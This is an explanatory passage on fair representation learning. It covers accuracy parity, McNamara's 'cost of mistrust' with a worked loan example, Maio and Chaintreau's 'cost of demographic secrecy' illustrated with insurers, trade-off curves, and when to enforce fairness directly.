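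*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that the minimum could be large in criminal justice, where base rates may differ widely. It considers an alternative, *accuracy parity*, which requires only that both groups have the same error rate. Unlike demographic parity, accuracy parity never rules out a perfect model, since such a model makes no errors in either group.

Zhao and Gordon argue that fair features also help to equalise error rates. They prove that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three things: the errors that even the best rule for each group would make, the statistical distance between the groups, and the disagreement between the two best rules. Fair features shrink the distance, but the sum can never be smaller than the difference in base rates, because the theorem also covers a model that refuses everyone, and that model's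 error rate in each group is the group's base rate. On Adult the theorem therefore can't guarantee a difference below 0.197, although the network without an adversary already had a difference of 0.115.

### The cost of mistrust

To isolate the loss from separation, one can compare a data user who has only cleaned features with a trusted party that has the raw data and the same aims. McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, does this with a single objective:

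combined risk = risk for the outcome − λ × risk for the group

The risk for the outcome is a weighted error rate in predicting repayment. The risk for the group is a weighted error rate in guessing "A" for everyone the bank approves and "B" for everyone it refuses. The group risk is high when the decisions reveal little about the group, so subtracting it from the outcome risk rewards fairness. The weight λ sets how much fairness counts, and two thresholds, c_Y and c_S, set how much each kind of mistake counts. The cost of mistrust is the lowest combined risk the data user can reach with Z minus the lowest the trusted party can reach with X.

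Suppose there are two equally common types of applicant. Both thresholds are 0.5 and λ is 1. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every decision rule, approving a type changes the combined risk by:

share of applicants × [(0.5 − chance of repaying) − λ × (0.5 − share in group A)]

Refusing a type adds nothing.

| | Chance of repaying | Share in group A | Change in risk if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
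| Type 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 × (−0.4 + 0.2) = −0.10 |
| Type 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = +0.05 |
| Both types merged | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1 × (−0.05 − 0) = −0.05 |

A trusted party approves type 1, refuses type 2 and gets a combined risk of −0.10. If the builder merges the types, the bank has to approve everyone or refuse everyone. Its better option is to approve everyone, which gives a risk of −0.05. The difference between the two risks, 0.05, is the cost of mistrust.

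The cost of mistrust is small here because two large changes partly offset each other. Merging the types raises the share of wrong decisions from 15 to 45 percent but closes a parity gap of 0.4. With these settings, the combined risk counts half of the extra errors and a quarter of the reduction in the gap, so the cost is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. A bank that wants to know how much accuracy it will lose therefore needs the error rates as well as the cost of mistrust.

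The loss of accuracy also depends on λ. If λ were 1.75, the trusted party would also approve both types, because refusing type 2 would create too large a gap, so merging the types would lose no accuracy. In general, no accuracy is lost if the builder merges only people whom the trusted party would have treated alike.

McNamara's measure counts the gap in one direction only, which is a weakness. In McNamara's example, merging two types has a cost of 0.05. The first type repays 30 percent of the time and is 60 percent group A, while the second repays 50 percent of the time and is 40 percent group A. The trusted party approves only the second type, which creates a gap of 0.2 in favour of group B. The bank with merged data refuses everyone and has no gap. Both make the wrong decision 40 percent of the time, so the whole cost comes from counting the gap in favour of group B as a benefit. If the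 regulator treats gaps in both directions as equally bad, separation has no cost in this case.

The builder can limit the cost of mistrust without seeing any outcomes, provided that small changes in a record make only small changes in the chances of repaying and of belonging to group A:

cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λ × l_S) × average distance between x and f(x)

Here l_Y and l_S are the most that the two chances can change per unit of distance. If l_Y is 0.5, l_S is 0.3, λ is 1 and the encoder moves records by 0.1 on average, the cost is at most 0.08. The builder can measure the distance and estimate l_S. But l_Y describes how repayment depends on the data, so a credit bureau that has never seen a loan record has to assume a value or ask the bank for one.

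McNamara and colleagues found in their 2017 experiments on Adult and ProPublica that the cost of mistrust rose as the builder put more weight on fairness. But the risk for the outcome alone rose only slightly, particularly on Adult. They suggest that removing information about sex does little harm when other columns unrelated to sex can still predict income.

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, explain that accuracy falls because the builder restricts the features to stop hostile users from discriminating, and those restrictions also apply to users who never intended to. An honest bank, for example, can't tell the two types of applicant apart because a dishonest bank could have misused the distinction.

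### One buyer, then several

For a single buyer with a known task, separation need not reduce accuracy. Maio and Chaintreau prove this for exact parity. They call a representation *demographically secret* if every category has the same mix of groups as the whole population. The builder can work out the most accurate fair decisions and publish only those decisions as the representation. Since the two groups receive each decision at the same rate, the representation is demographically secret, and the buyer can follow the decisions.

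Kozdoba and colleagues extend the argument to approximate parity. They prove that for a yes-or-no task, under any limit on the parity gap, the best possible accuracy is the same whether a model is trained directly or uses fair features. Both results assume that the builder knows the task and can predict its outcomes, but a credit bureau without loan records cannot predict them.

With two buyers, secrecy itself can reduce accuracy. Maio, Chaintreau and Ziani (2023), in *Incentives for representation and exchanges*, illustrate the problem with a data broker that serves a car insurer and a health insurer. The following example has the same structure, with age as the sensitive attribute:

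| Customer | Age group | Good risk for car insurer | Good risk for health insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Older | No | No |
| 3 | Younger | Yes | No |
| 4 | Younger | No | Yes |

With the raw data, each insurer can accept exactly its good risks, which are one older and one younger customer. Both insurers therefore satisfy parity without losing any accuracy.

To hide age, the broker has to put each older customer in a category with a younger one. If it pairs customer 1 with 3 and customer 2 with 4, the car insurer is still right about all four. But the health insurer can no longer tell a good risk from a bad one in either pair, so it is right about only two. If the broker pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 instead, the two insurers' results are swapped. Either way, the insurers make six correct decisions in total instead of eight. Maio and Chaintreau call this loss of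 a quarter the *cost of demographic secrecy*, to distinguish it from the cost of fairness.

The broker has to commit to one representation for all its buyers. If it gave each insurer the pairing that suits it, two insurers could combine their data to identify every customer and therefore learn everyone's age group.

This small example is not a special case. For any population with two equally large groups, Maio and Chaintreau construct a set of tasks for which secrecy costs at least an eighth of the correct decisions, even though fairness costs nothing. If the size of the population is a power of two, they can raise this to a quarter. These tasks are as awkward as possible, however, so they also studied tasks with random answers. For n tasks and a population of size V, the expected costs grow as follows:

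- the cost of fairness grows in proportion to n × √V;
- the cost of secrecy grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2) × √V, so every two additional tasks double this minimum.

The exponential growth comes from the number of possible answer patterns, which is 32 for five yes-or-no tasks. The broker can pair an older and a younger customer without causing a mistake if they have the same pattern. But by chance, each pattern will be slightly more common in one group, and the people left over must share a category with someone who has a different pattern, which forces at least one mistake per pair.

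Exponential growth does little harm when there are few tasks. With about a million people and five tasks, nearly everyone has a partner in the other group with the same five answers. Only a few thousand people are left over, and the loss is well under 1 percent of the roughly five million decisions. The loss becomes a substantial share when the number of tasks is large relative to the population. Maio and Chaintreau also assumed that the tasks are unrelated to each other and to the groups. Real tasks are often related to both, a case the two researchers left for later work.

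In the same random model, the approach based on buyers' incentives can usually avoid the loss of accuracy caused by secrecy, though it offers no protection against hostile buyers. For five tasks and a million people, Maio and Chaintreau prove that, with a probability of at least 70 percent, some representation lets every buyer reach its best fair result just by maximising profit.

### How close real models come to the best trade-off

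Theory gives the smallest possible loss in accuracy, but trained models can lose far more. To measure how much more, researchers estimate a trade-off curve, which gives the best accuracy possible at each level of unfairness.

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes two such curves. The *label-space* curve shows the best any method could do, even if it knew everyone's outcome and group, so it depends only on how the two are related. The *data-space* curve shows the best a system can do when it has to learn from the available data, such as photographs. Results between the two curves are possible only with additional data.

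For demographic parity, the label-space curve reflects the same conflict as Zhao and Gordon's theorem. For equalized odds, the curve shows no loss of accuracy, because perfect decisions have an error rate of zero in both groups. Any loss under equalized odds therefore comes from imperfect data or training.

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate both curves by training a network to produce features that are as informative as possible about the outcome, with a penalty for any dependence on the sensitive attribute. They repeat this for many penalty weights, fit an ordinary classifier to each set of features, and plot its accuracy against its unfairness. Because the curves come from trained networks, the true optimum may be better than they show.

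They then compared the curves with existing fair representation methods and with the features of more than 1,000 pretrained image models. About 900 of these models had learned from labelled images, and about 100 could classify images without training on the specific task. Across several datasets and tasks, most of the methods and models were far from the estimated data-space curve, so they could have been more accurate at the same level of fairness, or fairer at the same accuracy.

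This result is encouraging for builders because it means much of the loss is avoidable. But it doesn't measure how much separating the duties reduces accuracy. Most of the pretrained models weren't designed to hide a sensitive attribute, and the curve comes from features trained for the specific task. A builder who doesn't know the task cannot expect to reach the curve.

The optimal curves that Kozdoba and colleagues calculated without training an encoder have the same limitation. A regulator can use them as a standard to see how far a builder's features are from the best possible ones for a given task. The calculated optimum also matched or beat almost all the methods they tested for training fair classifiers directly.

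Pouget and colleagues compare decision trees trained on the new task with trees trained on a different one. This comes closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost by reusing features, because it includes the loss from not knowing the task, which none of the optimal curves include.

### When to enforce fairness directly

A trusted party that has X, S and Y doesn't need a representation. Menon and Williamson worked out the rule that minimises the combined risk, and McNamara uses it as the standard for comparison:

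approve if (chance of repaying − c_Y) ≥ λ × (chance of belonging to group A − c_S)

The bank trains one ordinary model to predict repayment and another to predict the group, then combines their outputs. The more likely an applicant is to belong to group A, the higher their chance of repaying has to be for the bank to approve the loan. In the example with two types, the bank approves type 1, because 0.4 is greater than 0.2, and refuses type 2, because −0.3 is less than −0.2. If the regulator changes λ, the bank can adjust its decisions without retraining either model, which most fair representations don't allow.

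If the encoder uses only X, direct enforcement is in principle always at least as accurate as basing decisions on Z, because the trusted party can run the encoder itself and make the same decisions. An encoder that also uses S, like the one that computes income ranks, may give the bank information that the bank could not get from X, so a fair comparison would let the trusted party use S too.

Experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Kong and colleagues showed that the direct methods don't always perform better in practice. Those results reflect how well each method trains and don't contradict the theory.

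McNamara recommends considering direct methods when there is good reason to trust a single data user, for example because it reports its decisions to a regulator and faces enforceable penalties for unfair ones. Even if direct methods are simpler and at least as accurate in theory, McNamara argues that fair representations solve a different problem, which is to limit the unfairness of decisions made by someone the regulator does not trust.

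In the example with two types of applicant, a bank that has the raw data can apply the direct rule, but it can also set λ to zero or approve people in whatever way creates the largest gap, which is 0.4. With the merged data, no rule based on the features can create any gap. This guarantee comes with extra errors, and it adds little for a regulator who can already rely on the bank.

According to McNamara, fair representations are most useful when data users have a financial incentive to put accuracy first, or when the builder releases data to the public and cannot foresee how people will use it. Secrecy is also likely to reduce accuracy most in a public release, because a single representation then has to serve the largest number of unrelated tasks.
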